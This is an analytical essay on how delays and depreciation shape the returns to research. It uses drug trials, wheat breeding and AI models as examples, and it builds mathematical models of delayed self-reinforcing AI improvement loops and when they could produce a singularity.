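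The later stages of drug development remain long. No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a treatment for the skin disease psoriasis, which beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial in June 2026. IntuitionLabs dates the start of its design to around 2016, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) puts the FDA decision in early 2027. That is about eleven years, even though the designers began with a target that other researchers had already validated. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug is disputed, because the designers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning.

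Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, fits the label better. In a Phase IIa trial, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. This early result is encouraging, but 12 weeks is short for a chronic disease. According to IntuitionLabs, Insilico planned a Phase III trial with 320 patients. In September 2026, Pacheco reported in *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* that the trial had started.

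Other results are mixed. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than traditional ones in Phase I, but that the advantage may not last. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial. Fortune (2025) reports that a Recursion drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels proved safe in a mid-stage trial, but there was little evidence that it worked.

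None of these trials tests the AI of late 2026. A drug now in Phase III came from software that is several years old, so even if today's models are far better at choosing drugs, nobody would have clinical proof yet. For the same reason, nobody has shown that today's models can shorten the trials.

### Could AI compress a century of medicine?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that sufficiently capable AI would speed up far more than molecule design. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that it could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. The AI he has in mind would do everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments through robots or human staff.

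He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools for measuring or changing living cells. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend on skill. The same few people often make several, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

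Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat some of them. He is more optimistic than most about clinical trials. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The first COVID-19 vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He thinks a very good drug could realistically take about a year from start to finish.

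Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of it, rats with their ovaries removed, and nearly 84 percent of its Phase III trials succeed, against about 58 percent for all diseases. Yet those trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough to occur. The cost, between $500 million and $1 billion, has driven investors away, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

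As Amodei could point out, a trial of a much better osteoporosis drug would need fewer fractures to show that the drug works, but a side effect that takes three years to appear would not appear any sooner. Infections also accumulated quickly in the vaccine trials because of the pandemic, and the nine-month figure excludes the long earlier research on the mRNA technology behind the vaccines.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI might find more of these early signs, but researchers would still need long-term patient data to show that a sign predicts the later outcome, and regulators would have to accept it. For bone density, this took 12 years. Teslo thinks the main obstacles were scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process, all of which governments could improve without AI.

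Amodei and Teslo disagree partly because Amodei predicts how much progress will arrive in a decade, while Teslo is mostly concerned with how long each drug takes. If AI produced ten times as many good drugs, companies could test many of them at once, provided they could find enough patients and money, and a seven-year trial would delay the benefits without reducing them. Testing in parallel helps less when each discovery depends on the previous one. Teslo points out that AI needs data from human trials to get better at predicting which drugs will work, and those data arrive only as fast as the trials produce them.

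### Ten times faster thinking on a 17-year path

Suppose a drug takes 17 years to reach patients: three years of thinking, four of laboratory work, six of waiting for patients' outcomes, one of regulatory review and three of uptake. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured all five stages for a typical drug. The table shows the years left after three successive changes.

| Stage | Today | Thinking ten times faster | Laboratory work ten times faster too | Trials and review also cut to one year |
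|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Laboratory | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Patients' outcomes and review | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Uptake | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 4.7 |

Thinking ten times faster shortens the path to patients by only 16 percent, and infinitely fast thinking would still leave 14 years. The last change, which Amodei and Teslo disagree about, saves the most time.

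Faster thinking saves a much larger share of the total time if the count starts earlier. If the same drug depends on an idea that people overlooked for 25 years, as they did with CRISPR, the whole path takes 42 years, of which 28 are thinking time in a broad sense. Making that part ten times faster cuts the total to 16.8 years, or by 60 percent. Amodei's case is strongest for medicines that scientists could already have developed if they had noticed the right idea. Even those would take about 14 years to get from the idea to widespread use, unless the laboratory work, the trials or the uptake also became faster.

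## How fast the value of research fades

Marquis wheat reached farmers seventeen years after the first cross, and seven years later rust was already ruining it. Agricultural economists have mostly worried about the long wait before research is put to use. Economists who study industrial companies usually assume that there is no wait and that research starts to lose value as soon as a company has paid for it.

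### The 15 percent convention

Their usual tool is the perpetual inventory model, which treats knowledge like a stock of machines that gradually wears out. Each year the stock loses a fixed share of its value and gains whatever new research is ready for use:

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t−1) + S(t−g)

As before, K is the knowledge stock and S is research spending. The new terms are g, the gestation lag in years, and δ, the depreciation rate, which is the share of the stock that disappears each year. This δ is unrelated to the one in the gamma curve.

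In the most common version, g is zero and δ is 15 percent. A dollar of research then has its greatest effect in the year a company spends it. After five years, 44 cents' worth is left, and after ten years, 20 cents. About 80 percent of the dollar's total effect arrives in the first ten years, compared with about half a percent under the older gamma curve for farming.

Devin Serfas, Julian Alston and Philip Pardey collected 1,464 estimates of the rate of return to industrial research, from 128 studies. Alston and Pardey report that 97.3 percent of the estimates came from this model, 88.2 percent assumed no gestation lag, and 64.4 percent set depreciation at exactly 15 percent.

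Hall (2007) traces that figure to Zvi Griliches in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*. But Griliches did not believe that research takes effect without a gestation lag. In 1992 he wrote that "the more or less contemporaneous timing of such effects is just not possible".

The convention survives partly because, when spending grows steadily, different values of δ fit the data almost equally well, as with the lag in farm studies. But the estimated rate of return still depends on δ, because δ affects both the size of the stock and how much of it the company has to replace each year. If a company's research spending grows by 5 percent a year, its knowledge stock settles at about five times annual spending when δ is 15 percent, and just under three times when δ is 30 percent.

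Companies report short gestation lags. Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, cite an American survey of 6,381 firms in which research took 1.94 years on average to start contributing to profit. Drug companies reported the longest lag, four years. Clinical trials alone last more than seven years, so the drug companies' answers may cover only the later part of a project, or research on drugs already on sale.

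### Estimates for different industries

Li and Hall estimated δ separately for ten American industries, using data from 1987 to 2007. They assumed that a company spends on research until it expects the last dollar to bring in just enough profit to cover its cost, so it spends less if the profit fades quickly. They looked for the δ that best explained each industry's research spending, given its sales, a two-year gestation lag and a normal return of 8.9 percent a year.

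The table shows seven of the ten industries. The last column comes from a second set of estimates in the same paper. Li and Hall state the same lag and the same return for both sets.

| Industry | Depreciation per year | Left after five years | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 11.2% | 55% | 16.9% |
| Communication equipment | 19.2% | 34% | 16.8% |
| Semiconductors | 22.6% | 28% | 28.4% |
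| Software | 30.8% | 16% | 40.0% |
| Computers | 36.3% | 10% | 24.0% |
| Computer system design | 48.9% | 3% | 26.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 73.3% | 0.1% | 27.7% |

In both sets of figures, drug research fades slowly and software research fades fast, but several of the other figures differ widely between the sets. The method also doesn't reliably distinguish rapid fading from poor profits. American car makers were losing money in this period, and when Li and Hall assumed a return of 1 percent instead of 8.9 percent, the estimated rate of fading for motor vehicle research fell from 73.3 percent to 11.9 percent.

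Estimates from other methods vary even more. The earlier ones that Li and Hall list for drug companies range from minus 11 percent to 100 percent a year. Asking companies directly has not resolved the disagreement. In a British survey, people who answered more than once for the same company gave answers about the useful life of research that differed by 3.9 years on average, when the median answer was six years.

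Research clearly seems to lose value faster when an industry is in upheaval. Hall used stock prices to infer that research at computer and instrument makers lost almost half its value each year in the mid-1980s, when personal computers were displacing older machines. Li and Hall find that software research faded more slowly between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, and suggest that Windows computers with Intel chips had given programmers a more stable base to work on. A δ for software taken from one decade could therefore be badly wrong in the next.

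### Losing profit and losing knowledge

Almost all of these estimates measure how quickly research stops earning money for the company that paid for it, which economists call private depreciation. Social depreciation is the decline in what the research adds to everybody's output or health, and it can be much slower.

When cheap copies of the blood pressure drug amlodipine went on sale in America in 2007, Pfizer lost most of its sales of the drug there. The private value of the research collapsed, but its social value probably rose that year, because the pills worked as well as before and more people could afford them.

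Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, estimated the private rate from patent renewals. In the 1930s, several European countries charged patent holders an annual fee that rose as the patent aged. An owner would presumably pay only if the patent still earned at least that much. Because fees rose faster in some countries than in others, Pakes and Schankerman could work out how many owners stopped paying because of the fees and how many because their revenue was shrinking. They estimated that revenue fell by 25 percent a year, with a plausible range of 18 to 36 percent.

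The estimate of 25 percent a year was checked against a survey of about 35 companies, which said the products of their research were virtually obsolete after roughly nine years. If revenue fell 25 percent a year, about a tenth of the original amount would be left by then. If it fell 5 percent a year, as some earlier economists had assumed, 64 percent would be left, which few companies would describe as obsolete.

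Pakes and Schankerman stated explicitly that the knowledge had not become less productive. Revenue falls because rivals learn how the invention works and customers switch to newer inventions. Using an invention tends to reveal how it works, and scientists who change jobs take what they know with them. Rapid private depreciation can therefore be a sign that knowledge is spreading, which benefits everyone except the inventor.

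Even private depreciation may be slower than these figures suggest. In *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (2017), de Rassenfosse and Jaffe used a survey that recorded the revenue from Australian inventions, rather than inferring it from fees or stock prices. Revenue fell by 8 to 9 percent a year in the first two years and by 1 to 5 percent a year after that. Patents slowed the decline by only one or two percentage points. Direct records of revenue seem better evidence than a model of how companies ought to behave, although Australian inventions may not be typical of the industries in the table.

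Hall got very different results from two indirect methods. For American manufacturers between 1974 and 2003, she estimated depreciation of 28 percent a year from stock prices, but minus 6 percent from the link between research and sales, which would mean that research gained value with age. Both figures describe private returns, because sales also depend on the prices a company can charge. The gap between them is therefore not the difference between the loss to companies and the loss to society. Hall thinks part of it may arise because companies cannot expand their research quickly when it becomes more profitable.

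Farm studies come closer to measuring social depreciation because they relate research to the productivity of whole states or countries, regardless of who profits. In the trapezoidal lag model, the decline in research's effect on productivity alone takes twenty years.

### What wears out on a farm

Some farm knowledge does stop being useful to society. Stem rust evolves, so a gene that protected wheat in one decade may not protect it in the next. Insects become resistant to pesticides, and a crop variety bred for one climate may do badly when the climate changes. Breeders therefore do a good deal of maintenance research, which keeps yields from falling but doesn't raise them. Alston and Pardey cite work by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who showed that before 1940 American wheat growers needed a steady supply of new varieties just to maintain their yields as pests evolved and farming moved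 north and west.

The average age of American wheat varieties has continued to fall. Alston and Pardey put the average, weighted by area, at 36.4 years in 1919 and 9.3 in 2019. Varieties more than fifteen years old covered 68.8 percent of the wheat area in 1919 and 10.0 percent in 2019.

On these figures alone, the value of wheat research now seems to fade about four times as fast, but farmers also have many more varieties to choose from. By the mid-2010s, about 70 new varieties were appearing each year, many suited to particular local conditions. A farmer may replace a nine-year-old variety because it is vulnerable to a new strain of rust, or only because a newer variety is slightly better. Yields grew by only about 1 percent a year on average over the century, so much of the turnover probably brought small gains or none.

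The ages of the wheat varieties also fit poorly with the idea that research has its greatest effect immediately. In 2019, varieties that farmers had grown for three years or less covered 10.5 percent of the area. If the area followed the 15 percent formula with no gestation lag, they would have covered nearly 39 percent. Varieties between four and fifteen years old covered almost four fifths of the area, because a new variety takes years to spread. These ages exclude the time breeders spent developing the varieties.

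Farmers stopped growing Marquis when Thatcher replaced it, but society may not have lost the research behind it. One test is how good later wheat would have been if nobody had bred Marquis. If breeders could have produced an equally good Thatcher from other parents, the contribution of Marquis ended when farmers abandoned it. If they needed Marquis, part of every Thatcher harvest was still a return on the 1892 cross that produced Marquis. Age records can't distinguish these cases because they show only when farmers stopped growing a variety, not how much its descendants depended on it.

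### Constant research, constant productivity

If all research eventually loses its value, a country that spends the same amount on it every year will end up with no productivity growth at all. Alston and Pardey call this "potentially surprising", but it follows directly from the perpetual inventory formula. The stock stops changing when the yearly loss, δ × K, equals the yearly addition, S. That happens at

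K = S / δ

With spending of 15 a year and depreciation of 15 percent, the stock settles at 100. At that point, each year's research only replaces the 15 units lost to depreciation. If the country doubles its spending to 30 and keeps it there, the stock climbs toward 200 and levels off. Productivity also rises for a while and then levels off. The trapezoid and the gamma curve lead to the same result, because their weights also fall to zero eventually.

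The depreciation rate determines how soon growth stops. The table starts with a stock of 100 and constant spending of 15 a year. The 2 percent rate is an illustration of slow social depreciation, since nobody has reliably measured the actual social rate.

| Years of constant spending | Stock if 15% fades each year | If 2% fades | If nothing fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 219 | 250 |
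| 20 | 100 | 316 | 400 |
| 50 | 100 | 513 | 850 |

At 2 percent, the stock also has a ceiling, 750, but is still well below it after fifty years. With the elasticity of 0.21 that Wang and colleagues found for American farming, fifty years of constant research would raise productivity by about 57 percent if nothing faded, about 41 percent if 2 percent faded each year, and not at all if 15 percent did. A forecaster who mistook the private rate for the social rate would therefore predict stagnation when the country could expect decades of growth.

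The zero-growth result also requires all research to lose its value eventually. If even a tenth of each year's research stayed useful forever, the stock of useful research would grow without limit and productivity would keep rising, though more and more slowly. People still use the wheel, so a small permanent share seems likely. I therefore treat zero growth as a warning about what constant spending can achieve over a few decades when research fades fast, but I am more doubtful about it as a forecast for the distant future.

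Growth models in which ideas last for ever do not produce this result. Alston and Pardey criticise a well-known example from 2020 by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, in which research raises productivity at once and permanently. In that model, constant spending raises productivity by the same amount every year, and spending a constant share of a growing economy raises it by the same percentage every year. Neither pattern can continue if all knowledge fades and each addition to the stock raises productivity by less than the one before.

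When Wang and colleagues fitted this kind of model to American farm data, it implied that more research lowers productivity. This is strong evidence against the model as a whole, at least for farming. It is weaker evidence against the assumption that ideas last, because the model also assumes no delay between research and its effects, and either assumption could have caused the failure.

When spending grows steadily, the depreciation rate matters much less, and so does the lag. Faster fading leaves a smaller stock of research at every date, but the stock still eventually grows as fast as spending. Fading can matter more in a feedback loop, where research effort depends on earlier results.

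### What happens to a superseded AI model

An AI company's lead from a new model can disappear within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched the full version of o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and let anybody download it. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In April it announced it would withdraw the model from developers in July, because the newer GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at a small fraction of the price.

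Li and Hall's 31 percent a year for software looks slow next to these cases. DeepSeek was a rival, so R1 threatened OpenAI's profits. But another OpenAI product replaced GPT-4.5, so the company could keep both the customers and whatever it had learned. The commercial life of a single model is therefore a poor guide to how long a company benefits from its research.

Methods stay useful much longer than models. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a technique called attention to translation networks, which at the time read text one word at a time. Attention let a network look back at the most relevant words in a sentence. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which kept attention but dropped the word-by-word reading. Leading language models still relied on transformers in 2025, when hardly anybody would have wanted to use a translation system from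 2014.

Ideas within a method can stay in use after the method itself is replaced. Adam, a 2014 procedure for adjusting a network during training, was a standard choice for a decade. In 2025, Moonshot trained its large model Kimi K2 with a version of a newer procedure, Muon. Muon calculates the adjustments differently, but like Adam it uses a running average of earlier adjustments, an idea that dates from the 1960s.

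Models can also pass on what they have learned more directly than wheat can. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, and training smaller models on them made those models much better at reasoning. The smaller models will still work if a company stops running R1. As with Marquis, R1's lasting contribution is whatever later models could not have achieved as soon without it.

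Some AI research does wear out the way rust resistance does. A filter that blocks known tricks for misusing a model becomes less effective as people invent new ones. Test questions stop being informative once they leak into training data. Instructions carefully tuned for one model may work badly with the next. Other findings may help small models but turn out to be useless for large ones.

For the software loop, the relevant loss is lost research productivity. If a laboratory stopped improving its algorithms, they would run just as well on the same chips a year later, even if a rival released a cheaper model. A forecaster who used a depreciation rate of 15 or 31 percent in the loop would probably be counting lost profits as lost knowledge. A rate of zero may be a little too low, because some findings stop working at larger scale, but these examples are too few to estimate a better rate.

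## What delay does to a self-reinforcing loop

In the loops described earlier, improvements arrived in separate rounds. In practice, laboratories improve AI continuously, using the AI they already have, and each gain reaches researchers after a delay. An equation for the speed of progress can represent this, and the delay changes only one term.

### A model of the loop

Let a be the natural logarithm of AI capability, meaning the amount of research work that AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever capability doubles, a rises by 0.69. The speed at which a rises, written a′, is

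a′(t) = g × exp(m × a(t−τ) − d × a(t))

Here g is the speed at the start, when a is zero. (In the knowledge stock formula, g stood for the gestation lag, which is unrelated.) The term with m represents the help that AI gives to research. A 1 percent rise in capability speeds up progress by m percent after the generation time τ. The term with d represents rising difficulty. Each 1 percent of progress immediately makes further progress d percent slower.

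Loop strength R is m divided by d. If doubling research input doubles the pace of progress, the returns to research, r, are 1/d, so this is the same R as before. Neither m nor d is well known. The most uncertain relationship in the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is how algorithmic progress responds to more capable AI, according to a 2026 note that two of the paper's authors wrote for METR, an organisation that tests how capable AI systems are.

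Without a delay, the two terms combine and the speed becomes g × exp((m − d) × a). If R is below one, progress keeps slowing down. If R is exactly one, a rises at a constant speed and capability grows exponentially. If R is above one, every gain speeds up the next, and a reaches infinity at the date

t = 1 / (g × (m − d))

This is a finite-time singularity, meaning growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. Almost no one expects this to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) takes it as a sign that some factor missing from the model must take over before that date, but says the equation may still describe a large part of the rise.

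### The same loop with a one-year delay

Suppose g is 1.1 a year, so capability at first triples every year. Suppose also that m is 0.6 and d is 0.4, which makes R 1.5. These values are illustrative, and the results below are original calculations. Without a delay, the singularity comes after 1/(1.1 × 0.2), or about 4.5, years.

With a delay of one year, the equation has to be solved a year at a time. It gets simpler if B stands for capability raised to the power d, because the rising difficulty then cancels out:

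B′(t) = d × g × B(t−τ)^R

Let capability, which equals B to the power 2.5, be 1 up to the start, so that B is also 1. Throughout the first year, researchers use AI from before the start, so B rises at a steady 0.44 per year to 1.44, and capability reaches 2.5. In the second year, B rises at 0.44 times the 1.5th power of its value a year earlier. That adds 0.60 and takes B to 2.04, so capability after two years is 5.9 times its starting level. Without a delay, it would be 18 times.

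The table compares this "standing start" with three other cases. In the first column, any help AI gives does not grow with its capability (m is zero). The "running start" has the same one-year delay, but capability was already tripling every year before year zero.

| Years | No feedback | One-year delay, standing start | One-year delay, running start | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
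| 2 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 16 | 74 | 220 |
| 4 | 13 | 49 | 570 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 18 | 180 | 6,900 | infinite after 4.5 years |

In the first year of the standing start, measured progress would follow the same curve as with no feedback, even though the loop is strong enough to accelerate on its own.

The standing start also exaggerates the effect of a delay. It assumes that AI had not been improving beforehand, so researchers work with the same tools for a whole year. In the running start, researchers at year zero are using AI only a third as capable as the newest. If they still make progress at 1.1 a year, their research must be more productive than in the standing start (g is about 2.1), and better tools reach them from the first day. The result is then close to the no-delay case for two years. A forecaster who starts from the observed pace of AI progress has already counted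 much of the delay, because laboratories reached that pace while working with the previous year's improvements. Reality is probably somewhere between the two starts, because AI has been improving for years but has only recently done much of the research.

Shorter delays slow growth less. If capability is not already growing when the loop starts, after two years it reaches 7.9 times its original level with a six-month delay and about 14 times with a one-month delay.

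### Why a fixed delay rules out infinity

With a fixed delay there is no singularity, however strong the loop. Progress during the first year depends on AI that already exists, whose capability is finite, so *a* can only rise by a finite amount. Progress in the second year depends on the capability reached in the first, which is also finite, and the same holds for every later year. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, both for a model equivalent to the one here and for a version in which ideas arrive at random times.

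Even with the delay, growth is extremely fast. Over the long run, a is multiplied by about R in every period of length τ. Since a is the logarithm of capability, capability grows double-exponentially, meaning that its exponent grows exponentially. Li and colleagues give an example with an R of 1.386 and a delay of three months, in which the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Without the delay, capability in their model becomes infinite in less than 17 months.

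The simple rule that a is multiplied by R each round can take a long time to become accurate. In the standing start above, a nearly doubles in the second year, but the yearly multiple then falls to about 1.26 in the ninth year before it begins to climb toward 1.5. By the tenth year, capability has grown by a factor of about 30 million. The rule is therefore a poor guide to the years a forecaster is likely to care about.

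The proof also requires every feedback channel to have a delay, as Li and colleagues point out. In the example, the total help m is 0.6. If 0.45 of it arrived at once and 0.15 after a year, the instantaneous part alone would exceed the rising difficulty of 0.4, and the singularity would return. The singularity would not return if only 0.3 arrived at once. Nothing in AI research is instantaneous, but a channel that takes hours would look much the same on a scale of years.

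A loop with a one-month delay never reaches infinity, but it stays close to one that does, until capability is growing by a large factor every month. We can therefore infer very little about the next few years from the absence of a singularity alone.

### How fast a small lead can grow

Near the threshold, whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks is more informative than the whole trajectory. For example, two AI projects might be identical except that one starts 1 percent ahead. If the loop is strong enough, the leader's better AI helps it extend the lead. Otherwise the lead shrinks, because the leader meets harder problems first.

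Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates the growth rate of such a lead. In the notation used here, v is the speed at which a is currently rising and s is the growth rate of the lead, and they satisfy

s + v × d = v × m × exp(−s × τ)

At the threshold, the lead neither grows nor shrinks, so s is zero. The exponential term then equals one for any τ, v cancels from both sides, and m equals d. The threshold is therefore R = 1, regardless of the delay or the speed of research. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold.

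At the threshold, capability grows exponentially with or without a delay, but a delay still makes growth slower. If m and d are both 0.4 and g is 1.1, capability triples every year without a delay. With a one-year delay, it settles into growing 2.2-fold a year, because researchers are always using AI that is a year behind.

Above the threshold, the delay limits what extra research effort can achieve. The table shows the factor by which the lead grows in a year, using the earlier example with R at 1.5.

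| Speed of research (v) | No delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 11 | 9.0 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1.5 |

When research becomes ten times faster, the lead without a delay goes from growing by a quarter each year to growing ninefold. With the delay, the increase is far smaller. Burtsev shows that s can never exceed

ln R / τ

which means that the lead can't be multiplied by more than R per trip round the loop. If researchers get their next generation of AI in a year, no amount of staff or computing will make this year's lead help them sooner. To go faster, they have to shorten the trip or strengthen the loop.

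A loop that has only just passed the threshold is very hard to recognise. If R were 1.05 in the same example, the lead would grow by about 1.5 percent a year with the delay and 2.2 percent without it. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, since a laboratory with many people and chips can also progress quickly. Identifying such a loop would require estimating m and d over several successive generations.

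These results hold only while v, m and d stay roughly constant. Burtsev also considers a research paradigm with a limited number of good ideas. As researchers use them up, d rises without limit, so R must eventually fall below one even if AI keeps getting better at research. The loop then stops amplifying, but the capability already gained remains. A new paradigm could restart the loop.

The cap of ln R / τ also generously assumes that research can go arbitrarily fast between rounds. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. In AI research, more chips allow more experiments at once, but they do not shorten a single experiment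 whose steps depend on one another. A million AI researchers would also need enough different useful tasks.

Trammell expects tools for dividing up research to improve too, and the result depends on how quickly they do. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the usual acceleration follows. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology itself, the acceleration still happens, but later. If they improve just enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate only once. Almost no one has measured which of these cases is closest to the truth.

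### Rounds that keep getting shorter

So far we have held τ fixed, but AI might shorten it. Ord counts trips round the loop to work out how much τ would have to shrink to produce a singularity. Each trip adds a finite amount to capability, so capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the loop completes infinitely many trips before then. That requires the durations of the trips to add up to a finite total.

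In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on computers and work out how to double computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months, because each doubling makes the researchers think twice as fast. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years.

Ord proves that a feedback loop produces a singularity if and only if the durations of successive trips around the loop have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit. Satisfying one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the durations add up to infinity, so there is no singularity even if every trip multiplies capability by a huge and growing number. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth trip adds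 only 1/n to capability.

Those two loops would be practically impossible to tell apart. The first million trips take 14.4 years in one and 13.5 in the other. The singularity in the second comes after about 101 years, by which time much else could have happened. Ord similarly concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what comes later. Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. Capability that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is accelerating, but it never becomes infinite if that pattern continues.

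Ord distinguishes generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, from doubling time, which also falls when a trip brings a larger gain. In the fixed-delay example, doubling time shrinks toward zero while generation time stays at one year. Only generation time determines whether a singularity is possible, so Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report it.

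Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. They currently range from decades for replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for the main stage of training a model, to seconds for rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. A model that keeps rewriting its own instructions would probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself stayed the same.

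Suppose the first trip around the loop takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With no minimum trip time, infinitely many trips would fit within ten years. If no trip can take less than a month, the loop reaches that limit after 24 trips, or about 9.2 years. If each trip improves capability by 10 percent, capability has risen about tenfold by then. The growth rate then stops rising, but capability roughly triples every year, compared with a 10 percent gain in the first year.

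Ord describes a plausible course of events in which growth begins at the speed of human research, accelerates while AI shortens each cycle of the loop, settles into a much faster exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as improvements run out. Even this could be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

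### Training time that shrinks with better software

The main objection to treating τ as fixed is that better software also makes training faster. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a case where AI does all the research. When training efficiency doubles, a lab can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

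Forethought assumes that if retraining were unnecessary, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the laboratory must also halve the training time to double the pace of the whole loop, which it can do with a sixth doubling in efficiency. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 percent longer, but it does not stop. If software needed only one doubling without retraining, it would need two with it, so the delay matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

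Each set of six doublings in this loop takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, so the loop meets Ord's first condition for as long as this pattern lasts. The pattern can't last for ever, and it also depends on the laboratory being able to spread each training run over more chips at once. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow the loop much more if the laboratory can't do this.

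A second calculation, in a simple spreadsheet model, found a larger effect. It starts with very fast software progress and a completed training run of 100 days. If the laboratory then trains its model continuously, the time to reach infinity rises from about 5 months to 16. Little changes in the first 60 days because the new training has to outweigh the 100 days already completed. With an initial run of 30 days, the time roughly doubles. Part of the slowdown is probably not due to the training delay, because the slower version uses only half of its computing power to find better algorithms.

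Forethought attributes the gap between 20 percent and a factor of three to how suddenly automation arrives. The first calculation assumes that laboratories have shortened their training runs gradually as progress sped up. The second starts with today's long runs and research that is suddenly ten times faster. The delay therefore matters more when automation is sudden, as with the standing and running starts above. I find the gradual case more natural for the software loop, although neither calculation shows how short a training run could become.

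### From one delay to many

A single delay is a simplification, because some improvements reach researchers within days and others only with the next large training run. Lag weights can describe these varying delays, as they do for farm research. The weight w(n) is the share of an improvement's total effect that arrives n years later, and the weights add up to one.

The calculation is easiest when research is so fast that only the waiting limits progress, as in the bottom row of the table on leads. Today's lead is then R times a weighted average of past leads. If the lead grows at a steady rate s, its size n years ago was exp(−s × n) times its size today, so s must satisfy

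1 = R × Σ w(n) × exp(−s × n)

where Σ means adding up over all n. If the effect is spread continuously over time, an integral replaces the sum. If the whole effect arrives after exactly τ years, the equation reduces to s = ln R / τ, which is Burtsev's cap.

The toy weights from the beginning serve as a check. They were 0, 0.6 and 0.4 for research done one, two and three years ago. With an R of 2, the lead grows by a factor of 1.34 every year, so a lead of 1 today was 0.56 two years ago and 0.42 three years ago. The weighted average of those earlier leads is 0.5, and multiplying it by R gives today's lead of 1.

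Epidemiologists use the same equation to link how many people each patient infects to how fast an outbreak grows. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* includes this equation, with infections in place of improvements. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses the version with a single delay, which assumes every infection takes the average time to cause the next.

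The table shows the results of using the earlier lag curves in this equation. These are original calculations, not published estimates. They show what would happen if a self-reinforcing loop had the lags that economists assume for industry or estimate for farms. Nobody has shown that AI research has either set of lags. The growth rates are continuously compounded and apply to the lead, or in the long run to *a* itself, so capability grows faster than these rates.

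| Lag curve | Average lag | Growth per year if R = 2 | Growth per year if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, fading 15% a year from the start | 6.7 years | 15% | 135% |
| The same after a two-year gestation lag | 8.7 years | 10% | 45% |
| Farm gamma curve with its peak at year 13 | 16 years | 4.6% | 19% |
| Farm gamma curve with its peak at year 24 | 27 years | 2.7% | 10% |

With an R of 2, a lead doubles in under five years on the industrial curve and in about 26 years on the older farm curve. All four loops are above the threshold and would accelerate unaided. A forecaster who knew R exactly but chose the wrong lag curve could still misjudge the speed by more than a factor of five, or more than thirteen if R were 10.

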